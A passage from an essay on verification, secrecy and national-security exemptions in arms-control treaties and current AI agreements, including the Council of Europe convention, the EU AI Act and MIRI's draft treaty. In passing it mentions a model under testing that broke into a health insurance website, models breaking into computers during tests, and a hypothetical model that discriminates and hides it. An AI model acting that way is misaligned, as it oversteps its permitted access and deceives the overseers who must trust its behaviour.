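Less than two years later, India's parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*. Section 4 allows the government to deny a request to inspect a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against the country's national security or "economic interests". This power covers fewer sites than the American one but allows an additional reason for refusing. The act's chapter *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, also bans inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside India.

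Tucker wrote that India had emulated the American sample ban. The resemblance and the timing support this but do not prove it, because a government with secrets to protect could have thought of the same clause independently. In the *Discussion on the Chemical Weapons Convention Bill, 2000* (2000) in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, Mani Shankar Aiyar said that the government had deliberately waited for the United States to ratify the convention before presenting the bill. G. M. Banatwalla wanted India's parliament to be consulted on later changes to the convention and cited the US Senate's power to add reservations. Indian politicians were clearly following what the United States did, but none of those who spoke before the minister's reply mentioned the American refusal power or sample ban.

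The evidence for other countries is weaker. In 2001 Tucker reported that Russia had taken steps to copy the exemptions. Smithson told a Senate subcommittee in her *Prepared Statement* (2002) that Russian and Chinese officials had privately said their countries "would not hesitate to cite" the American exemptions to keep inspectors away. The officials may have hoped she would repeat these threats in Washington. By 2007 India was the only country Tucker named as having put the sample ban into law.

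The evidence that countries copied the United States is clearer for behaviour during inspections. The Americans had limited the number of munitions that inspectors could tag for later checks. According to Smithson, Russia and South Korea then set limits too and gave the American reasons almost word for word. India objected to weighing equipment after American officials had done so. Smithson relied heavily on anonymous interviews and was campaigning for the exemptions' repeal, but copying is easier to recognise when a country repeats an argument than when it borrows an idea.

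None of this shows that an exemption has helped anyone hide chemical weapons. India's national authority, the NACWC, reports that the country completed its weapons-related inspections within the convention's time limits. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first ten years, so no American president had the opportunity to refuse one in that period. Tucker gave several reasons for the lack of requests, including fear of revealing intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection. The exemptions may have added to members' reluctance, but they had enough other reasons to hesitate.

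### A nuclear exclusion that costs less

The United States has a similar exemption in its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 2009. An Additional Protocol gives the agency more information about a country's nuclear work than a standard inspection agreement does, and lets inspectors visit more places. The American version copies the agency's model text but excludes any case that the American government decides would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated locations and information.

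The exclusion looks as broad as the one in the chemical weapons law, but it does much less damage, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors in other countries are looking for a secret bomb programme, whereas the existence of the American programme is already public.

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American companies escaped inspection. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept inspections at American nuclear sites, except those with direct national security significance. This meant American companies could share the burden while warheads stayed off limits to inspectors.

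The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans the United States from having chemical weapons at all. A secret stockpile would probably be at a military site, where a national security claim is easiest to make. The same wording can therefore exempt something irrelevant to one treaty but central to another.

Negotiators of an AI agreement have to ask what the duty is for before they decide whether to accept a security exemption. A promise to report large commercial training runs would still be mostly effective if military laboratories were exempt, as long as governments did not move commercial work into them. But the exemption would remove almost everything from a promise to show that humans approve major military actions. If the duty is meant to warn other countries of accidents, the exemption would exclude the ones most likely to look like attacks, because those would involve models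 that armies and intelligence agencies use.

### When a refusal stops being evidence

Governments learn something from a state's refusal to share information about its AI research if honest states seldom refuse. An exemption for domestic law or national security permits honest states to refuse, so other governments learn less from a refusal.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 10 per cent of states are cheating and that 90 per cent of the cheats refuse an inspection. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 go to cheats, who refuse 90, and 900 go to honest states. The table shows what happens as honest states refuse more often.

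| Share of honest states that refuse | Refusals by cheats | Refusals by honest states | Chance that a state that refuses is cheating | Chance that a state that accepts is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% | 2.7% |

In the first row, a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, which would justify serious suspicion. In the last row it raises the chance only to 14 per cent, because honest states refuse six times as often while cheating states refuse at the same rate as before. To bring the chance back to 50 per cent, another government would need additional evidence, such as a satellite image, that was six times as likely to turn up if the state was cheating as if it was honest.

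The calculation depends on the assumption that an exemption makes honest states refuse more often, which nobody has measured. But honest states do have reasons to refuse. When inspectors wanted to weigh American containers of chemical agent, their hosts objected on safety grounds. Officials admitted privately to Smithson's sources that some containers were not full, so weighing them would have revealed errors in the American declaration. The United States was destroying these weapons and planned to keep none. It was avoiding embarrassment, as Britain was when it kept inspectors away from its empty arsenals in the 1930s.

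Honest states can refuse inspection even without an exemption, as Saddam Hussein did at the presidential palaces. American officials took those refusals as signs of cheating. An exemption makes such mistakes harder to correct because an honest state can cite the clause instead of explaining its refusal, and a cheating state would do the same.

Other governments learn even less from an omission in a declaration than from a refusal. The inspectors in The Hague would know if the president had turned them away, but if a government used a security exemption to leave a military AI model out of its yearly declaration, other governments would not know that anything was missing.

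### Reciprocity and later statutes

States usually claim any freedom that a rival enjoys. The United States sent its declaration of chemical factories three years late, so European companies received most of the early industry inspections. Tucker reported that in 1999 the European governments refused to accept any more until the Americans complied. Iran, which was also late, could use the American delay as an excuse. The Europeans were reacting to a broken obligation, not an exemption, but a government whose rival uses an exemption has much the same complaint.

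An exemption can also discourage the state that has it from requesting inspections under the treaty. The United States has accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but did not request a challenge inspection there. In 2001, Tucker suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power to refuse inspections while he was in office, so that the United States could request one without the other country claiming the same right to refuse.

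A state can also widen an exemption for domestic law by changing that law, without renegotiating the treaty. If an AI agreement signed in 2022 had exempted whatever domestic law forbade disclosing, China could have withheld more a year later, when it broadened its definition of espionage. The United States could have done the same in 2025 if its export controls on model weights had taken effect. Neither change was aimed at a treaty, and neither government would have had to tell the other that it was now obliged to disclose less.

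The duty of good faith limits these exemptions somewhat. A state that passed a secrecy law to avoid a disclosure it had just promised would have trouble defending itself in court. But governments pass secrecy laws for many reasons, and another state would find it very difficult to prove that avoiding the disclosure was the deciding one.

### The case for exemptions

Powerful states may not join a treaty that has no exemptions, and a weak duty that binds the United States and China could be more useful than a strict one that binds neither. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, and it would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. The exemptions did not prevent the convention's most important task, as the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 under international inspection.

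The United States' Additional Protocol, which excludes American weapons sites, is a clearer example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept any inspections, so without that exclusion the United States would almost certainly have accepted none.

Exemptions may also help treaties to last. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) modelled governments that promise low tariffs but cannot predict how strongly their voters will object later. An escape clause lets a government under heavy pressure suspend its promise temporarily instead of breaking the agreement and perhaps causing it to collapse. Governments are also more willing to sign an agreement that has such a clause.

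The argument depends on governments losing something when they use an escape clause. Otherwise they will use it whenever they like, and the promise becomes worthless. Trade agreements can impose such a loss because everyone can see a tariff. A government that raises one to protect an industry may have to compensate its trading partners or let them raise tariffs of their own.

Security exceptions have no such built-in deterrent, yet governments used the one in the GATT sparingly for decades after 1947, presumably because they understood that others could copy them. This restraint is the best evidence that a self-judging clause need not destroy a treaty. It comes from trade, where importers, exporters and foreign governments quickly notice when a country uses the clause, and where the countries involved have a lot of ordinary business to lose.

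A state can use an exemption from a duty to disclose information without anyone noticing. The defence of escape clauses therefore applies better to visible acts, such as refusing an inspection or declining to answer a question, than to omissions from a report. It would apply to omissions too if states had to announce that they were withholding something and roughly why. France's agreement with Djibouti required this, and France's failure to do it was the only breach the ICJ found.

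Coe and Vaynman's model gives another reason to expect some exemptions. If inspections are intrusive enough to endanger the inspected state, exempting its most sensitive sites can make an agreement possible, but it also lowers the chance of detecting cheating. An exemption is worthwhile when inspecting the site would reveal many secrets but little about compliance. In a treaty on training runs, this would justify exempting the rooms where intelligence analysts use a finished model, but not a classified data centre large enough to train a new one.

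The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Smithson's or Tucker's. The United States probably would not have joined either the chemical or the nuclear agreement without some exemption. But neither case shows that it needed a power to refuse any inspection for a reason that the president alone judges and never has to state. American officials had said they did not expect to use this power, yet India adopted something similar within two years, and other governments told Smithson they were ready to use the American text as an excuse.

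## What existing AI agreements require and exempt

Governments have negotiated several agreements on AI, most of which exempt military and intelligence work. Very few require one state to tell another anything about a particular model. A European treaty, which countries on other continents helped write, comes closest.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

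Two articles of the treaty deal with informing other governments (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 24 requires each party to report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public bodies and companies. Such a report would probably list laws and regulators, not training runs or test results.

Under Article 25(2), the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly help or harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The article sets no deadline and does not specify which facts to send, and "as appropriate" leaves much to the sender's judgement.

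Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence altogether. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

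The research exemption limits transparency less than the other two because it leaves Article 25(2) in force. If a company's researchers found that a new training method made models discriminate against some patients and hide it, their government would have to consider telling the other parties. The government would have no such duty if an army laboratory found the same thing.

If Australia and the United States had both been bound by the convention in June 2026, Article 25(2) would arguably have covered the Medicare break-in. OpenAI was still testing the model, but the break-in was a risk that arose in research, and it involved a health insurance website. The US government could still have waited until September and argued that the timing was appropriate.

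The national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention lacks the words "it considers", which let each state judge for itself whether the GATT's security exception applies. The convention's explanatory report adds that the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so the convention still covers a dual-use system when its owner intends it for other purposes. Another party could therefore object that a government had stretched the exemption. But it could not take the dispute to court without that government's agreement, because Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides choose. In practice, each government would decide for itself what the exemption covers.

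### How the exemptions came about

A committee of the Council's member states drafted the convention between 2022 and 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, though states did much of the drafting in a closed group.

An early Council of Europe draft mentioned "economic, security and other interests" in its preamble but excluded only national defence from the convention's scope. The general exemption for national security came later. The text that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, after the second of three readings, was still entirely provisional.

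Governments also disagreed about whether the convention should apply to companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States and some of its allies wanted it to bind only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover the private sector too. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private AI, but it can either apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A government that relies on voluntary measures may have little information to exchange under Article 25(2), since it cannot make companies tell it about their research.

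According to the explanatory report, the defence exemption comes from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. On national security, the report notes that human rights treaties still apply. An intelligence agency that interferes with someone's rights needs a legal basis and, where those treaties require it, must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. The research exemption covers only work that poses no threat to anyone's rights, and once a developer releases a system, its design and development must comply with the convention too.

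In early 2024, dozens of civil society groups asked the negotiators to reject a blanket exemption for national security and to treat companies and public bodies alike. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* praised the treaty's intent but criticized "the usual exclusions and exemptions". It accepted that so many governments would not have agreed without them.

The governments' argument about national security is a better answer to their own citizens than to other states. A person whom an intelligence agency has monitored with AI may still be able to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. But human rights treaties do not generally require Britain to tell Norway what British intelligence agencies' models can do, so the exemption leaves a gap in transparency between states.

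### Is the convention in force?

Albania became the 21st signatory of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed in 2024 under President Joe Biden, but signing does not bind a state to carry out the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

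The convention does not appear to be in force. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. In August 2026 the law professor Magliveras (2026) wrote that nobody had ratified, which overlooked the EU but suggests that few others had. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so even a fifth ratification on 5 December 2026 would not bring it into force until 1 April 2027.

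### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies, but it also requires EU governments to inform each other about some risky AI systems. Under Article 79, a national regulator that finds such a system breaking the rules must tell the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond its own country.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company operates them. The Act does apply when a police force uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement. Article 2 also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research. It excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market too, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

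The Act's preamble explains these exclusions. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. EU lawmakers considered international law more suitable for regulating military AI, because armies use lethal force. They excluded research to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing innovation.

Critics answered that the treaties did not require such a broad exclusion for national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the bulk collection of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But the court was interpreting an older privacy law, whereas the AI Act's exclusion is written into the Act itself. The court can still overrule a government on whether a system's purpose is "exclusively" military.

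The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore still has duties for the model, even though the army's targeting software is exempt. A larger gap is that the duty to notify the Commission of a large training run applies only to companies that put models on the European market. A laboratory in California could train a model purely for its own research without having to notify the Commission.

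### The United Nations

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly (2025) set the terms for the scientific panel on AI that its members had agreed to establish, and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report. They cannot require a government or a company to share unpublished results. The United States voted against the experts' appointment in February 2026, arguing that the UN was overreaching.

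The Global Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras noted that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

Governments discuss military AI separately, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and in Geneva. This makes a dispute about weapons less likely to delay work on AI for hospitals or schools. But a general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army. The panel could report how often models break into computers during tests, but not what an army might do with that ability.

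The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. It adopted two more in 2025, including one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The 2024 resolution invited governments to send the Secretary-General their views on the opportunities and risks of military AI. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so governments are not obliged to respond.

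More than 50 governments have also endorsed an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the State Department launched in 2023. They pledged to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out. The declaration is not legally binding, each government decides what is appropriate, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

### The network of safety institutes

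In November 2024 nine governments and the European Commission launched a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's founding statement lists sharing the results of national evaluations as one way for members to work together on testing, but only "as appropriate". This is the most useful disclosure mentioned in any of these agreements. However, the statement is not a treaty, and an institute can withhold its results without breaking a commitment.

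Cooperation can still be extensive when everybody consents. In 2024 Anthropic gave the British and American institutes access to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, which allowed them to test it jointly and publish a report on its abilities in biology, computer attacks and software development. The institutes have a practical reason to avoid compulsory exchange, since a company may stop cooperating if it thinks its results will go to ten governments. Because the network relies on consent, it is of little help when a company or a government wants to conceal bad news.

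### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
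- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

Under the second guardrail, developers would disclose information to governments and the public. The announcement does not say whether a government that learned of a danger would have to tell other governments. It also gives no deadline for reporting an AI incident, although it describes a British bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

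Nobody has published a text of the compact, so it has no exemptions yet. Britain will have to decide whether "developers" include military laboratories and their contractors. If the compact doesn't mention them, governments will probably assume that it covers only commercial AI, as most existing agreements do.

Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It may therefore ask other countries to make developers report incidents before it can compel its own developers to do so. One argument for this order is that a company facing strict rules in one country could move its work to another. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than the European convention. But G20 declarations are not legally binding,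 and because the group works by consensus, either country could insist on a national security exemption or refuse to agree.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed its own international AI body in July 2025, along with a 13-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the signatories. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

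Magliveras's analysis of the agreement shows that Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with those that can supply it, coordinating rules and technical standards, sharing best practices and encouraging open-source software. None of these functions obliges a member to report a training run, a test result or an accident. The foreign ministry's account of the signing does not mention the civilian limit. China has said WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in developing countries. A government that wants affordable AI for its schools has little reason to argue about weapons.

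WAICO could add disclosure rules later. Its council decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founders joined, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. Magliveras suggested that WAICO might issue binding principles without a new treaty, but a member that disliked them could leave after a year's notice.

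The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO could begin work with China and two other members. China was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead AI governance would attract little support without its popular models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which gives foreign governments more information than WAICO's rules require, but the companies can stop at any time.

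### Activities that no agreement covers

| Agreement | What governments must tell each other | Main exemptions | Who decides what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Periodic reports on implementation, and useful information "as appropriate" | National security, defence, most research before release | Each party, in practice |
| EU AI Act | Findings about risky systems that break the rules in more than one member state | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes; most research before release | The EU's Court of Justice, if someone brings a case |
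| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Military AI | The General Assembly, which set their terms |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Nothing, though they invite views | None needed, as they are voluntary | Each government |
| Safety institute network | Nothing, though members may share test results | None needed, as it is voluntary | Each institute |
| Manchester Compact | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
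| WAICO | Nothing about particular models | Military AI | Its council, presumably |

No agreement in the table binds both the United States and China to disclose anything. None requires a government to tell a rival that one of its companies has begun a large training run or how many chips its data centres contain, or to warn a rival promptly about an accident. No published rule requires such warnings through the new channel between Washington and Beijing either.

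Models that armies and intelligence agencies build or adapt for themselves are the most thoroughly exempt. The binding agreements exclude them, and the voluntary ones leave each government to decide what to reveal. No existing agreement would let the United States and China prove to each other that humans approve their major military actions.

Commercial models that companies use internally before release, or never release, are almost as well hidden. Article 25(2) of the Council of Europe convention could apply to some of their risks, but only between parties and only once the convention is in force. Burnham warned in November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Developers would do that work in their own laboratories, probably long before they had a product to sell, and both the convention and the AI Act exempt most research at that stage.

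## Treaty clauses that protect secrets without excusing refusal

Negotiators can protect secrets without exempting anyone, by keeping a duty in force and letting each government choose a safer way to perform it.

Suppose an AI treaty bans certain training runs, and one government asks to inspect another's data centre. If the treaty has an exemption for national security, the host could turn the inspectors away and still comply. Without that exemption, the host could cover equipment, close some rooms and decide which records to show, but it would still have to give the inspectors some evidence about its training runs. If it gave none, it would break the treaty and could not use its own secrecy laws as an excuse.

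The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections are the fullest example of treaty clauses that protect secrets without excusing refusal. The convention does not let a state refuse such an inspection, though American law lets the president do so.

### From request to report

*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex, set out what a government can do if it has doubts about another. The doubting government can ask the other for an explanation, and the other has ten days to reply. It can also request a challenge inspection without first asking for an explanation. Both texts are on an American government website, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

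A country requesting an inspection must name the site and the suspected violation, and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. This discourages frivolous requests, but the country may have to reveal what its spies have found. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then picks inspectors who come from neither the accusing nor the accused country. Neither country takes part when the OPCW's Executive Council votes on whether to stop the inspection.

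| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors enter the country | The host learns which site they want to see |
| By 12 hours after they enter | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| By 36 hours | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| By 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
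| Up to 84 hours more | They inspect the site, or stay longer if the host agrees |

The host can keep inspectors outside for five days after it learns which site they want to inspect. During that time, inspectors can photograph traffic, take air and soil samples around the boundary, and look into departing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars. Chemical weapons work tends to leave traces that are hard to remove in five days, but an AI developer could delete its records in minutes or send a model's weights off-site over a network while the inspectors waited outside.

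Within 20 days of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report. It can ask the OPCW to leave out unrelated secrets, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to do so. The report, which goes to every member, must also include an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspected state gave. If that state covered half the building, the report would record this, along with whatever the state offered instead. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the cost.

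### What the host may hide

During the inspection, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all. If they pick 10 rooms at random out of 40, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding a violation in a single room. If the violation takes up three rooms, the chance that they see at least one of them is

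1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%

Random selection therefore protects most of a site's secrets and still works fairly well against large violations, because a big training run would occupy many racks of chips. If 100 of a site's 1,000 racks were doing banned work, inspectors who picked 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 100. They would still need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

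The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitution's rules on property and searches, so the United States can insist on a warrant. It may also take measures necessary to protect national security. But it can't use either provision to hide a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. The convention suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. In a missile factory, an inspector at the doorway might see that a closed room had no pipes, tanks or special ventilation, without being able to study the missiles.

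The host has a duty to try to convince the inspectors, but if it honestly tries and fails, it does not have to open the room. This duty is still much stronger than an exemption, because the host has to act and the inspection report describes what it did. The rules are in an annex, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes are as binding as the articles. Some countries have written managed access into their own law. Australia's statute, in a version that the Australian Government (2014) published, has a separate section on it.

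Some of these measures, such as letting the host log off its computers, would not suit AI. Chemical inspectors lose little from this because their evidence is in the tanks and drains, but inspectors at a data centre would need the evidence on the computers.

### Keeping the inspectors quiet

Inspectors will still learn some secrets, so the convention also regulates how they handle them. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs, and lets a state label anything it hands over as confidential. Inspectors must not record unrelated things they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their general duty not to reveal secrets has no end date. The organisation must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential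 information about that state. Staff also follow guidelines, revised by the OPCW (2017), for classifying information by sensitivity, releasing it and investigating leaks.

The penalties for leaking are weaker than the rules against it. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, must discipline staff who leak, and in serious cases can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The annex sets no fines or prison terms, so a prosecution depends on a country having a law that covers the leak. In 1995 an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW was already discussing how countries might use their courts in such cases.

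The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. If a leak involves both a member state and the OPCW, a special commission considers the dispute, but the annex gives companies no right to compensation. This may be tolerable for a pesticide factory, but an AI company could lose far more if its training method leaked to a competitor, and punishing the inspector would not make the method secret again.

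### A right that no state has used

Scher noted in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that no state had ever used its right to a challenge inspection. The OPCW still has to be ready for one, and its head regularly reports on this to the Executive Council, as in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). So the convention's most admired procedure for protecting secrets has been tried only in exercises, and nobody knows how a hostile government would behave during those 108 hours.

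Syria is evidence against the idea that a right nobody uses can still deter cheating. It joined the convention in 2013 but declared only part of its stockpile. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, though it calls this uncharted territory.

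Inspectors got much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let them visit a military base in January 2026, according to the OPCW (2026). By May, searches with the new government's support had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as AFP reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Challenge inspections were meant to uncover the kind of secrets Assad's government had kept, but no member had requested one in more than a decade.

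Members do use the milder steps. The OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 23 November 2026 that some states had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The *Washington Post* had reported that Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine for use as a weapon. The OPCW has offered to help Sudan investigate.

States avoid challenge inspections partly because the government requesting one has to formally accuse another, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty that relied on accusations would probably have the same problem. A treaty would work better if a technical agency could start short-notice visits itself, as nuclear inspectors can.

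### How nuclear inspectors manage access

In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a standard text for Additional Protocols that lets its staff ask to visit a place, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. No government has to make an accusation first, and the agency makes such visits every year.

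The host can ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. Article 7 also says that the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This is stricter than the chemical rule because the limit on the host's precautions depends on what the inspectors need to find out rather than on how hard the host has tried.

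Under an older IAEA procedure, the special inspection, a state that refuses access has no exemption to rely on. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. On 1 April the agency's board found that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors still did not get in, but North Korea could not present its refusal as compliance, and other governments had a formal finding to act on within weeks.

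Iran later used managed access to delay. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex, to look for signs of past weapons research. Iran agreed to a special arrangement in July 2015, and that September its own technicians took samples while the agency monitored them. By then satellite images had shown extensive building work at the site. The samples contained two particles of what looked like processed uranium, too few to prove anything. An alternative to full access needs a deadline, because evidence may disappear while the parties negotiate how to collect it.

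### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gave more power to an international agency.

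Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a few exceptions. Developers could freely train models with less than 10²² FLOP. A government would have to report each run between the two limits before it started, and include all the training code and an estimate of the computation. Officials could also examine the training data under supervision.

The lower limit is small. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit, and assume that under good conditions it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the limit in

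10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds

or about a week. States would have to declare every larger group of chips and update the list at least every 90 days. The upper limit is low too. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, and the hypothetical frontier model described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed it 120 times over.

The two versions treat secrets very differently.

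| | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reports | The agency, which keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | A technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Who approves a reported run | The agency, or nobody if it does not respond within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China together |
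| Time to grant access | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Limit on challenge inspections | 20 a year in each country | 20 a year in each country |

The earlier version better protects a company's code from competitors. Scher and colleagues changed it because they believe the United States and China would insist on checking the evidence themselves. Inspectors could not carry data or storage devices out of a training site, but they could remember what they had read.

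The change to challenge inspections weakens the draft more. If both the United States and China have to approve every inspection, either can block inspections on its own territory. This amounts to a self-judging exception, although the article never mentions national security. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, and the suspected state has no vote. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto with monitors at declared data centres and each side's own intelligence, but neither gives inspectors access to a suspected secret site.

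The draft also says little about managed access. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what concerns the agreement, but the article on inspections does not say what a host may hide from view or what it must offer in return. A real treaty would need something like the chemical convention's list, probably in an annex.

Whistleblowers get the strongest protection. Any part of a company's non-disclosure agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a suspected violation is void. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison anyone for making such a report, and they must offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers and their families.

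### The draft without the halt

A government might want to know about a rival's AI research without wanting to stop it. Some of MIRI's disclosure rules would work just as well for that purpose, but others make sense only as part of a halt.

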